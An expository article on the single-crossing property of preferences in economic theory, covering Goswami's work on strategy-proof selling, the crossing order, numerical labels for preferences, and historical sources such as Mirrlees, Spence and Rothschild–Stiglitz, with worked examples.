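# The single-crossing property of preferences and the ordering of preferences along one dimension

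## What does it mean for the indifference curves of two preferences to cross only once?

The single-crossing property is a condition that economists place on a set of preferences. An indifference curve joins all the options that one person finds equally good. The property holds when no indifference curve of one person in the set meets an indifference curve of another person more than once. It appears in the theory of income tax, insurance, hiring, auctions and voting. In each of these fields, someone has to set a rule, such as a tax schedule or a price list, for people whose tastes nobody else can observe. If those tastes could be anything, it would be very hard to predict who will choose what. Single crossing restricts them enough that, under two mild further assumptions, everyone can be ordered by how willing they are to pay more to get more. A version for finite lists of options, common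 in the study of voting, compares rankings directly instead of using curves.

### A buyer, a payment and a chance of winning

Goswami (2024), in *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains*, works with about the simplest setting in which the property makes sense. A seller has one object and faces one buyer. The buyer ends up with a bundle (t, q), where t is a payment of zero or more and q is the probability, between 0 and 1, of getting the object. For example, (3, 0.5) means paying 3 for an even chance of getting it. q can also be a share of something divisible, as in Goswami's example of a soft-drink maker that licenses a vendor to sell only some of its brands.

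The buyer pays t whether or not she wins. If she instead pays an amount m only when she wins, t must be her expected payment, mq. If t were m, a buyer with no chance of winning (q = 0) would not care how large t was, which would violate the assumption that she always dislikes a higher payment.

A preference relation, or preference for short, is a complete and transitive ranking of all the bundles. Complete means that, for any two bundles, the buyer either prefers one or ranks them equal. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. For example, a buyer who values the object at 4 and ranks bundles by 4q − t prefers (1, 0.5) to (3, 0.9), because 4(0.5) − 1 = 1 is more than 4(0.9) − 3 = 0.6.

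Goswami also assumes that every preference is monotone and continuous. Monotone means that at the same q the buyer prefers to pay less, and at the same t she prefers a higher q. Continuous means that if she strictly prefers x to y, she also strictly prefers any bundle close enough to x over y. Continuity excludes a buyer who compares bundles by q and uses t only to break ties. That buyer is never indifferent between two different bundles, so each of her indifference curves is a single point, which cannot cross another curve.

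An indifference curve is the set of all bundles that a preference ranks equal to a given one. For the buyer with 4q − t, the curve through (1, 0.5) contains every bundle at which 4q − t equals 1, including (0, 0.25), (2, 0.75) and (3, 1).

With t on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical one, every such indifference curve slopes upwards. Suppose a buyer is indifferent between (t′, q′) and (t″, q″), where t″ is the larger payment. Then q″ must be larger than q′, because otherwise she would be paying more without getting more, and by monotonicity she would strictly prefer (t′, q′). The slope of the curve measures how much extra q she requires in return for paying one more unit, so a buyer with a flat curve requires little.

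Two bundles are diagonal if one of them has both the larger t and the larger q, and that one is called the larger bundle. Any two different bundles on the same indifference curve are diagonal. Buyers with monotone preferences can disagree only about diagonal pairs, because in any other pair of different bundles, one costs no more and offers no less, so every buyer picks it.

### The definition

Two different preferences have the single-crossing property if any indifference curve of one and any indifference curve of the other share at most one bundle. One curve of each preference passes through every bundle, so a curve of one meets a curve of the other at every bundle. The property requires that the same two curves not meet again at a different bundle.

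The property holds for two people exactly when there are no two different bundles between which both are indifferent. If a curve of one person and a curve of the other share the bundles x and y, then both people are indifferent between x and y. Conversely, if both are indifferent between x and y, then their curves through x also share y.

A domain is the set of preferences that a person is allowed to have in a model. For example, a seller who knows only that the buyer values the object between 1 and 2 might use the domain of all preferences θq − t with θ from 1 to 2. A domain is single-crossing if every two different preferences in it have the single-crossing property. Removing preferences from such a domain leaves it single-crossing, because every remaining pair already had the property.

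Goswami stresses that the single-crossing property concerns rankings, not the utility functions that express them. The formulas 4q − t, 8q − 2t and q − t/4 assign different numbers to the bundles but rank them identically, so they have the same indifference curves. It therefore makes no difference whether a modeller writes θ as a value placed on the object or as a weight on the payment. Many textbook versions of the condition restrict the derivatives of a utility function and so require it to be differentiable, which isn't necessary when the condition is stated as the number of times two indifference curves meet.

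### Two families that pass

A buyer who values an object at θ > 0 has the preferences θq − t. Along each indifference curve, θq − t equals a constant c, so the curve is the straight line q = (t + c)/θ, with slope 1/θ. The slope is 1 when θ = 1 and 1/2 when θ = 2. Indifference curves for different values of θ have different slopes and meet at most once, so this family of preferences is single-crossing.

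These preferences are quasilinear, meaning that the payment is simply subtracted, so each extra unit of money lowers the buyer's utility by the same amount however much the buyer has already paid. Single crossing can also hold without quasilinearity. In the family θq − t², again with θ above 0, each further unit lowers utility by more than the last. With θ = 2, a buyer whose payment rises from 0 to 0.1 needs an extra 0.005 of probability to stay indifferent, while a rise from 0.9 to 1 requires an extra 0.095. The indifference curves are pieces of parabolas, q = (t² + c)/θ, with slope 2t/θ.

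At any bundle with a positive payment, the indifference curve for a smaller θ is steeper than the curve for a larger θ, so two such curves can cross at most once. Where they meet, the steeper curve passes from below the other to above it, going from left to right. To meet again, it would have to come back down through the other curve, and there it would have to be the flatter of the two, which it never is. The algebra gives the same result. The gap between the curves for θ′ and θ″ is a constant plus t²(1/θ′ − 1/θ″), which either only rises or only falls as t grows from zero, so it equals zero at most once.

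Every curve in this family has slope 0 at t = 0, regardless of θ. Two curves with different θ that start from the same point on the vertical axis therefore have the same initial direction. They still separate immediately and never meet again, so their equal slopes at this boundary do not violate the single-crossing property.

### A pair that fails

Suppose one buyer ranks bundles by √q − t and another ranks them by q − t. Both preferences are quasilinear, monotone and continuous. Both buyers are indifferent between (0, 0) and (1, 1), since each formula equals 0 at both bundles. The first buyer's indifference curve through these bundles is q = t², and the second buyer's is q = t. The pair does not have the single-crossing property because these curves meet at both bundles.

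The slopes show why single crossing fails here. The curves of q − t have slope 1 everywhere. Those of √q − t have slope 2√q, which is below 1 when q is under 1/4 and above 1 when q is larger. The square-root buyer cares a lot about having some chance, but rather little about turning a fair chance into certainty. Only this buyer would accept a move from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.25), and only the other would accept a move from (0.5, 0.25) to (1.1, 1). Both moves lead to a larger bundle, so neither buyer is always more willing to pay more for more.

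Goswami makes the same point with the wider family q^δ − t, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Every preference in this family ranks (0, 0) equal to (1, 1), so any two of them have indifference curves that meet at both points, which violates single-crossing.

### Curves that touch

At q = 1/4 the two buyers' slopes are equal, and some of their curves touch there without crossing. The square-root buyer's curve q = t² and the other buyer's line q = t − 1/4 meet only at the bundle (1/2, 1/4), and the parabola lies above the line everywhere else. Meeting once in this way is not enough to satisfy the definition.

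But the definition covers every indifference curve of both preferences. Raising the line q = t − 0.25 by 0.01 gives q = t − 0.24, an indifference curve of q − t at a slightly better level, which cuts the parabola twice, at (0.4, 0.16) and (0.6, 0.36). As the line rises further, the two crossing points move apart, until at q = t they reach (0, 0) and (1, 1), the double crossing found earlier.

The same thing happens with any monotone and continuous preferences. Suppose one person's curve touches a second person's from above at some bundle inside the diagram and lies strictly above it on both sides. A slightly higher curve of the second person runs above the first person's curve at that bundle but, if it is close enough to the original, still runs below it a little to the left and right. The two curves must therefore cross on each side of the bundle, so they meet twice. This argument needs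 room on both sides, and there is no left side at t = 0, so the curves of θq − t² can all have the same slope there and still cross only once.

### Rich domains

A single-crossing domain can contain as few as one or two preferences. To obtain strong results, Goswami requires the domain to be rich, meaning that it has no gaps. A single-crossing domain is rich if, for every pair of diagonal bundles, some preference in the domain ranks the two equally.

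The family θq − t with all θ above 0 is rich. Take diagonal bundles (t′, q′) and (t″, q″), the second being the larger. The buyer is indifferent between them when θq′ − t′ = θq″ − t″, which gives

θ = (t″ − t′)/(q″ − q′).

Both differences are positive, so this θ is positive and belongs to the family. For (1, 0.2) and (3, 0.7), θ is 2/0.5 = 4, and 4q − t equals −0.2 at both. For θq − t², the same steps give θ = (t″² − t′²)/(q″ − q′), which is 16 for this pair. If θ is restricted to values from 1 to 2, the domain is still single-crossing but no longer rich, because no buyer in it is indifferent between (1, 0.2) and (3, 0.7).

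Goswami (2024) points out in *Strategy-proof Selling* that, in a rich domain, exactly one preference is indifferent between two given diagonal bundles. If two different preferences were, they would have indifference curves that meet at both bundles, and the single-crossing property allows them to meet only once.

A rich domain is therefore maximal, meaning that adding any other monotone and continuous preference would break the single-crossing property. Let R be such a preference outside the domain. By continuity, there is a positive payment t small enough that R ranks (t, 0.5) above (0, 0). R also ranks (t, 0) below (0, 0), so there is a q between 0 and 0.5 at which R ranks (t, q) and (0, 0) equal. These two bundles are diagonal, so by richness some preference S already in the domain also ranks them equal. R and S are different preferences whose indifference curves share two bundles, so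 the enlarged set is not single-crossing.

Goswami describes the property as a kind of algorithm. It starts with two preferences whose indifference curves cross only once, and adds another preference only if none of its curves meets a curve of an earlier one twice. The domain is rich when no other preference can be added. Which rich domain results depends on the starting preferences. For example, the families θq − t and θq − t² are both rich, but they cannot be merged, because the indifference curves of q − t and q − t² through (0, 0) meet again at (1, 1). A modeller who adopts one rich domain therefore excludes many ordinary preferences.

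### Orders, numbers and mechanisms

In the family θq − t, the parameter θ distinguishes the buyers and puts them in a linear order. A linear order on a set is a relation, "comes before", with three features: of any two different members, one comes before the other; no member comes before itself; and if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. The real numbers under "less than" are the standard example. Bundles under "smaller than" are not linearly ordered, because neither of the diagonal bundles (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.3) is smaller than the other. Monotone and continuous preferences whose indifference curves cross only once always have a linear order, even when no θ appears in the formulas.

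An injection is a map that assigns different outputs to different inputs. The map from the preference θq − t to the number θ is an injection, because different preferences of this form have different values of θ, and so indifference curves of different slope. If the map also rounded θ to the nearest whole number, it would no longer be an injection, because it would assign 1 to both a buyer with θ = 1.1 and a buyer with θ = 1.2.

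A mechanism is a rule that turns reported preferences into an outcome. With one buyer, the outcome is a bundle. For example, if a seller posts a price of 1.5, a buyer who reports θ of at least 1.5 gets (1.5, 1), and anyone else gets (0, 0). A mechanism is strategy-proof if no one can gain by reporting a false preference. The posted price is strategy-proof because a lie can only make the buyer pay more than her value or miss a purchase she would have liked. Handing over the object and charging whatever value the buyer reports is also a mechanism, but it is not strategy-proof, because a buyer with θ = 2 can save 1 by reporting 1.

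### Where the condition came from

Counting crossings began in pure mathematics. Two functions cross once when their difference changes sign once, and mathematicians wanted to know which operations keep the number of sign changes from growing. In *On Pólya frequency functions. II*, Schoenberg recalls his 1930 result about totally positive matrices, which are tables of numbers in which every square block, formed from any choice of rows and columns, has a determinant of zero or more. Multiplying a list of numbers by such a matrix never increases the number of sign changes in the list, so a difference that changes sign once will change sign at most once afterwards. Samuel Karlin brought this work together in his 1968 monograph on total positivity, and economists who study choice under uncertainty took the condition from there.

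Mirrlees (1971) is one of the economists whom Goswami credits with bringing single crossing into the design of contracts. *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* looks for the best income tax in a model where people share the same tastes for consumption x and working time y but differ in skill n. A person who works for time y supplies ny units of labour, and the tax can depend only on the labour supplied. To find the best tax, Mirrlees first had to work out which patterns of work a tax could bring about. His answer depends on assumption (B), that at a given level of consumption, the more a person already works, the more extra consumption it takes to make up for one per cent more work. Mirrlees notes that this is an assumption about preferences and not merely about the form of the utility function, and he thinks that few people violate it.

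Assumption (B) is a form of the single-crossing property. A more skilled person needs less time to supply the same labour, so by (B) she asks for less extra consumption in return for supplying one per cent more labour. With labour supplied on the horizontal axis and consumption on the vertical axis, her indifference curve is therefore flatter at every point. Mirrlees's first theorem shows that, under (B), a pattern of labour can arise from some tax schedule if and only if the labour supplied never falls as skill rises and nobody supplies more than the available time permits. Mirrlees warns that the theory becomes more complicated without (B).

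Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could learn about workers' ability from their schooling. In his example, the employer cannot distinguish workers who are worth 1 to it from workers who are worth 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay out if 1 is more than 2 − y*, and the more productive ones enrol if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so any y* between 1 and 2 separates the groups. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence calls the link between cost and productivity his critical assumption. With education on the horizontal axis and wages on the vertical one, it gives the two groups straight indifference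 curves with slopes 1 and 1/2. These are also the slopes for θq − t when θ = 1 and θ = 2, with t on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical one.

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) uses the crossing to explain why no single contract for all customers can last. The customers differ only in how likely they are to have an accident, and insurers cannot tell the high risks from the low risks. At any contract that both groups might buy, their indifference curves have different slopes, and the ratio of the slopes depends only on the two accident probabilities. With probabilities of 20 and 10 per cent, the high-risk curve is 4/9 as steep as the low-risk one. Because the curves cross at the shared contract, some other contract close by appeals to the low risks but not to the high risks. A rival insurer who offers it attracts only the low risks and makes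 a profit.

That conclusion can hold even when the curves only touch. Rothschild and Stiglitz also consider a case where all customers believe they face the same accident probability, but those who are actually safer mind risk less. The two groups' curves then touch at full insurance without crossing, so single crossing fails. But the curves still separate on either side of that point, and a contract placed between them again draws away only the safer customers.

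## Why does crossing once put all the preferences in one order?

The single-crossing property only limits how often two indifference curves meet. It still puts the preferences in order, because the indifference curves of any two preferences in a single-crossing domain cross in the same direction at every bundle.

### Cutting from above

For two preferences R′ and R″ and a bundle z, Goswami defines "R″ cuts R′ from above at z" to mean that every bundle smaller than z that is at least as good as z for R″ is also at least as good as z for R′. The bundles that a person prefers to z lie above that person's curve through z, so the curve for R″ is higher than the curve for R′ to the left of z. It meets the curve for R′ at z and continues below it.

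For example, the indifference curve of q − t through (1, 0.5) is q = t − 0.5, and that of 2q − t through the same bundle is q = t/2. At t = 0.8, q is 0.3 on the first curve and 0.4 on the second, so the second curve cuts the first from above at (1, 0.5).

R″ cuts R′ from above at z exactly when R″ ranks z above every smaller bundle that R′ ranks equal to z. In the example, the buyer with θ = 1 is indifferent between (0.8, 0.3) and (1, 0.5), while the buyer with θ = 2 prefers the larger bundle, (1, 0.5).

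To see why the two statements agree, first suppose that R″ cuts R′ from above at z, and let x be a smaller bundle that is as good as z under R′. By single crossing, x and z are not equally good under R″. If x were better under R″, it would still be better after a tiny increase in the payment in x, but it would now be worse than z under R′. That contradicts cutting from above. Conversely, suppose z is always better under R″ than the smaller bundles that are as good as z under R′, and let x be a smaller bundle that is worse than z under R′. Raising the q of x makes it as good as z under R′ before q reaches its level in z, because at that level the bundle would offer as much as z for less money. Under R″, z is better than this improved bundle, which is better than x, so x is worse than z under R″ too.

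The definition is informative only where t and q are both positive. No bundle is smaller than one with t = 0 or q = 0, so at such a bundle each preference trivially cuts the other from above.

### The direction never changes

R″ is above R′ in the crossing order if R″ ranks the larger of two diagonal bundles higher whenever R′ ranks them equal. This definition would be of little use if R″ ranked the larger bundle higher in some of these pairs and the smaller one higher in others. Single crossing rules that out because any pair that R′ ranks equal can be moved continuously to any other such pair, passing only through pairs that R′ ranks equal and R″ does not.

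Let x be the smaller bundle of a pair that R′ ranks equal, and y the larger.

1. Lower the q of x gradually to 0. As x gets worse, lower the q of y just enough to keep R′ indifferent. A suitable q always exists, because y with q = 0 would be worse than x, which costs less.
2. Raise the payment in x until it is only slightly below the payment in y, again lowering the q of y to match. Both bundles are now close together at the bottom of the diagram.
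3. Move both payments up or down by the same amount, and adjust the q of y to keep R′ indifferent. If the gap between the payments is small enough, some q up to 1 always makes up for it, and by continuity one small gap works for the whole distance.

Any other pair that R′ ranks equal can be moved in the same way, so reversing its steps completes the slide from the first pair to the second. Throughout the slide, the bundles stay diagonal and R′ ranks them equal, so R″ never ranks them equal. Because R″ is continuous, it could not switch from ranking the larger bundle higher to ranking the smaller one higher without ranking them equal at some point. R″ therefore ranks the larger bundle higher in every such pair or the smaller bundle higher in every such pair.

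Suppose R′ is given by q − t. One such slide starts at the pair (0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9), drops to (0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.4), narrows to (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.1), and ends at (3, 0) and (3.1, 0.1). The buyer with 2q − t prefers the larger bundle at every stage.

The slide also shows what goes wrong for q − t and √q − t, whose curves can meet twice. The first preference ranks (0, 0) and (s, s) equal for every s up to 1. The second ranks (s, s) higher when 0 < s < 1 and ranks the two equal when s = 1. If the smaller bundle then moves from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.25) while the larger stays at (1, 1), the second preference ranks the smaller higher. The direction of its ranking changes at the pair (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both preferences rank equal.

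For this step, Goswami relies on a 2015 proposition about economies in which two people exchange two goods. The proposition also assumes strictly convex preferences, meaning that a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either, but Goswami points out that the proof doesn't use convexity. The sliding argument doesn't use it either, so the curves may bend in any way as long as they slope upwards. The 2015 setting imposes monotonicity and single crossing only on interior bundles, so a slide in that setting would have to run just above the line q = 0 instead of along it.

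### From pairs to a linear order

A linear order must compare any two different preferences R′ and R″. By the previous result, for pairs of diagonal bundles that R′ ranks equal, R″ either always ranks the larger bundle higher or always ranks the smaller one higher. In the first case, R″ is above R′.

Suppose instead that R″ ranks the smaller bundle higher. Then R′ should be above R″. To prove this, let x be smaller than y, and suppose R′ ranks them equal while R″ ranks x higher. Lower the payment in y until R″ ranks the two equal. At that point y still costs more than x, because at equal payments everyone prefers the bundle with the higher q. R′ ranked the two equal before the payment fell, so it now ranks y higher. R′ therefore ranks the larger of two bundles higher when R″ ranks them equal, and since the direction never changes, this holds for every such pair.

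Two preferences cannot each be above the other. Suppose R′ is indifferent between x and y, and R″ prefers y. If the q of y is lowered until R″ is indifferent, R′ prefers x, the smaller bundle, so R′ is not above R″. No preference is above itself either, because it cannot be indifferent between two bundles and also prefer one.

It remains to prove transitivity. Let R₂ be above R₁, and R₃ above R₂. Take any diagonal bundles x and y that R₁ ranks equal, with y the larger. R₂ ranks y higher than x. Lower the q of y until R₂ ranks x equal to the reduced bundle y*, which is still larger than x. R₃ is above R₂, so it ranks y* higher than x. It also ranks y higher than y*, because y has a higher q at the same payment. R₃ therefore ranks y higher than x. This holds for every such pair that R₁ ranks equal, so R₃ is above R₁.

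Suppose three buyers have θ = 1, 2 and 4, and let x be (0, 0) and y be (0.5, 0.5). The first buyer is indifferent between x and y. Lowering q in y to 0.25 makes the second buyer indifferent between x and the new bundle, (0.5, 0.25). The third buyer values the new bundle at 4(0.25) − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than the value of x, 0, and values y at 1.5.

Goswami defines the crossing order on rich domains, but these proofs don't need richness because they vary the bundles and never require the domain to contain another preference. A single-crossing domain with gaps, such as θq − t with θ from 1 to 2, is therefore also linearly ordered. Adding or removing other preferences doesn't change which of two preferences is higher.

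### What continuity and monotonicity contribute

Monotonicity determines whether each adjustment makes a bundle better or worse, and continuity ensures that a gradual adjustment reaches indifference instead of jumping over it. Goswami stresses that the curves cross in the same way everywhere because of these two properties, not single crossing alone. Goswami mentions an example from the 2015 work in which preferences satisfy single crossing but are not both monotone and continuous.

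Without continuity, preferences can pass the single-crossing test even when they cannot be ordered. Suppose the buyers with utilities √q − t and q − t each break ties in favour of the higher q. Both preferences are still monotone, but neither buyer is now indifferent between any two different bundles. Each indifference curve is therefore a single bundle, so no two curves can meet twice. Yet the two buyers still cannot be ordered, because each accepts some larger bundles that the other refuses.

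Monotonicity matters just as much. Let t now be a transfer that some people pay and others receive. Compare a buyer, who pays t for q and has the preference q − t, with a worker, who receives t for doing an amount q of work and has the preference t − 1.5q. Both preferences are continuous, and their indifference curves are straight lines with slopes 1 and 2/3, so they cross at most once. But the buyer is indifferent between (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the worker prefers (0, 0). The worker is indifferent between (0, 0) and (1.5, 1), while the buyer prefers (0, 0). Neither person prefers the larger bundle when the other is indifferent, so neither preference is above the other.

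Monotonicity fails more mildly when the buyer pays the price t only on winning. A risk-neutral buyer then has the preference θq − qt. Every buyer is indifferent among all bundles with q = 0, so indifference sets for different θ share all these bundles and the original definition fails. Goswami restricts the comparison to bundles that give both buyers positive utility, where the slope of a curve is q/(θ − t). At (0.5, 0.5) this is 1 for θ = 1 and 1/3 for θ = 2. The buyer with the higher θ has the flatter curve at every such bundle, so two such curves meet at most once and the preferences are still ordered by θ.

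### The comparison rule

So far, the order describes how a higher preference ranks two bundles when a lower one is indifferent between them. Goswami extends this to cases where the lower preference ranks one bundle strictly above the other. If a preference ranks the larger of two diagonal bundles at least as high as the smaller, then every higher preference ranks the larger strictly above the smaller. If it ranks the smaller at least as high as the larger, then every lower preference ranks the smaller strictly above the larger.

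Goswami's proof uses the fact that some preference in a rich domain is indifferent between the two bundles. A preference that likes the larger one must be above that indifferent preference, and so must every preference higher still. In a domain with gaps, the indifferent preference may be missing, but we can adjust a bundle instead. If R prefers the larger bundle y to x, we lower the q of y until R is indifferent. Any higher preference then prefers the reduced bundle to x and y to the reduced bundle, so it prefers y to x. If R prefers x, we lower the payment in y until R is indifferent. Any lower preference then prefers x to the cheaper version of y, and so also to y itself.

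For example, the buyers with θ = 1 and θ = 2 each start with (0.2, 0.2) and may exchange it for a larger bundle.

| Larger bundle | Extra payment per unit of extra q | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.5 | accepts | accepts |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.5 | refuses | accepts |
| (1.4, 0.6) | 3 | refuses | refuses |

The fourth combination, in which only the buyer with θ = 1 accepts, never occurs. That buyer accepts only if the extra payment per unit of q is at most 1, and the other refuses only if it is at least 2.

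The rule also holds for longer menus. Suppose two people choose from the same menu, and the one with the lower preference picks x while the one with the higher preference picks a different bundle z. The two bundles must be diagonal, or both people would agree on which is better. Because the first person chose x, it is at least as good as z for the lower preference. If z were smaller than x, the comparison rule would make x strictly better for the higher preference, contradicting the choice of z. So z is larger than x. For example, when the menu is (0, 0), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.8), a buyer with θ = 0.25 picks the first bundle, one with θ = 1 the second and one with θ = 2 the third.

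### Definitions that start from a parameter

Many economists assume an order instead of deriving one. They give each person a number s, write a utility function that depends on s, and assume that people with a higher s lean more towards larger options. The assumption in Milgrom and Shannon's *Monotone Comparative Statics* (1994) is that if one person likes a larger option at least as much as a smaller one, so does everyone with a higher s, and if that person strictly prefers the larger option, so do the others. In the strict version, everyone with a higher s strictly prefers the larger option even if the first person is indifferent.

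Their theorem on monotone choice gives conditions under which the best option never falls as s increases. If the options form a single line from small to large, this holds for every possible menu if and only if the weak condition holds. When several options tie for best, the theorem compares the whole sets of best options. Under the strict condition, someone with a higher s never picks a smaller option than someone with a lower s from the same menu, however they break ties. When options have several components that can vary separately, the theorem also requires quasisupermodularity, which roughly means that if raising one component is worthwhile when the others are low, it is still worthwhile when they are high.

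For monotone and continuous preferences over bundles, crossing at most once is equivalent to the strict condition, provided s follows the crossing order. The comparison rule shows that crossing at most once implies the strict condition. Conversely, the strict condition rules out a second crossing. If the indifference curves of two people with different s met at two bundles, both people would be indifferent between those bundles, but the strict condition requires the person with the higher s to prefer the larger one.

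The weak condition does not guarantee that two buyers' indifference curves cross only once. Suppose one buyer ranks bundles by q − t, and another does the same for payments up to 1 but minds each further unit of payment only half as much. The second buyer is never less willing to accept a larger bundle, so the weak condition holds. But both are indifferent between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and their indifference curves through these points coincide wherever the payment is at most 1.

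A definition based on a parameter also depends on how that parameter numbers the preferences. In Goswami's family q − θt², θ measures how much the buyer minds paying. A higher θ means a lower place in the crossing order, so the Milgrom–Shannon condition fails with s = θ and holds with s = −θ. If someone numbered the same preferences at random, the condition would fail for both that numbering and its reverse. The curves would still cross at most once, because that property doesn't depend on the numbering.

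The Spence–Mirrlees condition, named after the economists behind the models of schooling and income tax, applies to differentiable utility functions and requires the indifference curve through every bundle to become flatter as s rises. If it becomes strictly flatter, curves for different values of s can cross only once. The weak slope condition also lets slopes stay equal as s rises. Milgrom and Shannon showed that it is equivalent to their weak condition on choices when utility functions are smooth and indifference curves are connected.

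Edlin and Shannon took up the strict versions in a 1998 comment on that paper. Under similar assumptions, a strict ranking of slopes implies the strict condition on choices, but the reverse is false. For example, take the preferences q − t − a(t − 1)³ with a of zero or more. Their indifference curves are

q = t + a(t − 1)³ + c,

with slope 1 + 3a(t − 1)². Any two curves with different values of a differ by a constant plus a multiple of (t − 1)³. That difference either always rises or always falls with t, so the curves meet at most once. But at t = 1 every curve has slope 1, whatever the value of a. The crossing order ranks these preferences strictly, with a smaller a in a higher place, even though their slopes are equal at every bundle with a payment of 1.

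## How does each preference get a number of its own?

The crossing order determines which of two preferences is higher, but it doesn't assign a number to either. In the family θq − t, the parameter θ can serve as the number. But if a domain is just a collection of indifference curves with no common formula, it has no such parameter. Theorem 2.1 of Goswami's *Strategy-proof Selling* shows that in any rich domain, each preference can be assigned a number constructed from the curves themselves. The construction is short, and most of it also works for domains that are not rich.

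### A quarter circle around (0, 0)

The construction uses only one indifference curve of each preference, the one through (0, 0), where the buyer pays nothing and gets nothing.

1. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1. Draw the quarter circle of radius δ around (0, 0), from (0, δ) on the vertical axis to (δ, 0) on the horizontal axis, and leave out both end points. This arc contains the bundles with t² + q² = δ² in which t and q are both positive.
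2. For each preference, follow the indifference curve through (0, 0) to the bundle where it meets the arc.
3. Keep the payment t of that bundle as the label of the preference.

Dropping q in the last step loses no information, because each payment t on the arc belongs to only one bundle, the one with q = √(δ² − t²).

Goswami doesn't explain why the curve meets the arc exactly once. Along the quarter circle from (0, δ) down to (δ, 0), the payment rises and q falls, so by monotonicity the bundle gets steadily worse for every buyer. The first bundle gives the buyer a chance of winning for free, which is better than (0, 0), while the last makes her pay for nothing, which is worse. By continuity, some bundle in between is as good as (0, 0), and there is only one because the bundles keep getting worse. In the diagram, the indifference curve climbs from the centre of the circle while the arc slopes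 down, and they meet where the curve leaves the disc.

The radius must not exceed 1, because q is at most 1. For example, the buyer with utility 0.5q − t has the curve q = 2t, which ends at (0.5, 1). That bundle is about 1.12 from (0, 0), so a quarter circle of radius 1.5 would not meet the curve.

### What each assumption contributes

Monotonicity and continuity give every preference exactly one label. They don't prevent two preferences from having the same label.

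The single-crossing property ensures that no two preferences get the same number. If the indifference curves of two different preferences through (0, 0) met the arc at the same bundle z, they would share two bundles, (0, 0) and z, and the property allows only one. The map from preferences to numbers is therefore injective.

The labels also follow the crossing order. Suppose R″ is above R′, and let z be the bundle where the curve of R′ meets the arc. Under R′, z is exactly as good as (0, 0). Since z is the larger of the two bundles, it is better than (0, 0) under R″. The bundle on the arc that is exactly as good as (0, 0) under R″ is therefore further down, where payments are higher, so R″ has the larger label.

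This step compares (0, 0) only with bundles on the arc, but the result holds across the whole diagram because any two preferences in the domain cross in the same direction everywhere. The direction of crossing changes for √q − t and q − t. The arc with δ = 0.5 gives them labels of 0.455 and 0.354 respectively, but the buyer with the larger label isn't always keener.

Richness affects only which numbers occur as labels. Every bundle on the arc is diagonal to (0, 0), so in a rich domain some preference is indifferent between that bundle and (0, 0), and every number between 0 and δ is the label of some preference. The end points 0 and δ are not labels, because no buyer with monotone preferences is indifferent between (0, 0) and a free chance of winning, or between (0, 0) and paying for no chance of winning. A rich domain therefore has no lowest or highest preference.

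If a single-crossing domain is not rich, its preferences still have different labels in the right order, but the labels may leave gaps. A domain of three preferences, for example, has only three labels. With δ = 0.5, the labels of the preferences θq − t with θ from 1 to 2 fill the interval from 0.354 to 0.447. If the domain also contains the preferences with θ from 3 to 4, their labels fill the interval from 0.474 to 0.485, which leaves a gap between 0.447 and 0.474.

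### Labels for two families

For θq − t, the indifference curve through (0, 0) is q = t/θ. It meets the arc where t² + t²/θ² = δ², so the label is

t = δθ/√(1 + θ²).

For θq − t², the curve is q = t²/θ, and it meets the arc where t² + t⁴/θ² = δ². This is a quadratic equation in t². When δ = 0.5, its positive solution is

t² = (√(θ⁴ + θ²) − θ²)/2,

and the label is the square root of that.

| θ | Label for θq − t | Label for θq − t² |
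|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.486 |

The labels rise with θ in both columns. They are larger in the second because t² is smaller than t when t is below 1, so a buyer with utility θq − t² minds these payments less than a buyer with the same θ in the first family.

We can also start from a label and find its preference. The label 0.3 belongs to the bundle (0.3, 0.4), since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². In the first family, the buyer who is indifferent between this bundle and (0, 0) has θ = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. In the second family, the indifferent buyer has θ = 0.3²/0.4 = 0.225.

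Labels follow the crossing order even when a parameter decreases along it, as θ does in the family q − θt². The preference with θ = 1 has the label 0.455. The preference with θ = 2 ranks bundles the same way as 0.5q − t², so its label is 0.393.

A seller could find an honest buyer's label without knowing any formula, by asking which bundles on the arc she would accept instead of (0, 0). A buyer with utility q − t accepts (0.3, 0.4) and refuses (0.4, 0.3), so her label lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Each further question about a payment in the remaining range narrows it toward 0.354.

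### The most a buyer would pay for certainty

A simpler label is the most the buyer would pay to get the object for certain. This is the payment T at which she is indifferent between (T, 1) and (0, 0). Goswami uses this label to compare several buyers who compete for one object. In the family θq − t, T is θ. In the family θq − t², T is √θ, so a buyer with θ = 2 would pay at most about 1.41.

If every preference in a single-crossing domain has such a T, then T works as a label just as well as the arc does. Because the bundles (0, 0) and (T, 1) are diagonal, two different preferences cannot have the same T. The higher preference has the larger T for the same reason as before.

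But some monotone and continuous preferences have no T. In the family θq − t/(1 + t), with θ above 0, the term t/(1 + t) grows with the payment t but always stays below 1. A buyer with θ = 1 therefore prefers (t, 1) to (0, 0) however large t is, and her indifference curve through (0, 0) approaches q = 1 without reaching it. The family is single-crossing because the slope of the curves, 1/(θ(1 + t)²), falls as θ rises. It is also rich because, for any two diagonal bundles, some positive θ makes them equally good.

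For θ below 1, T equals θ/(1 − θ), which is 1 when θ = 0.5. There is no T when θ is 1 or more. If we wrote "infinity" for all the missing values, the buyers with θ = 1, 2 and 3 would share a label even though their preferences differ. The arc still gives each buyer a different label. With δ = 0.5, the labels for θ = 0.5, 1 and 2 are 0.268, 0.408 and 0.473.

T can also fail to distinguish between preferences that are not single-crossing. For example, T equals 1 for every preference in the family qᵃ − t with a between 0 and 1.

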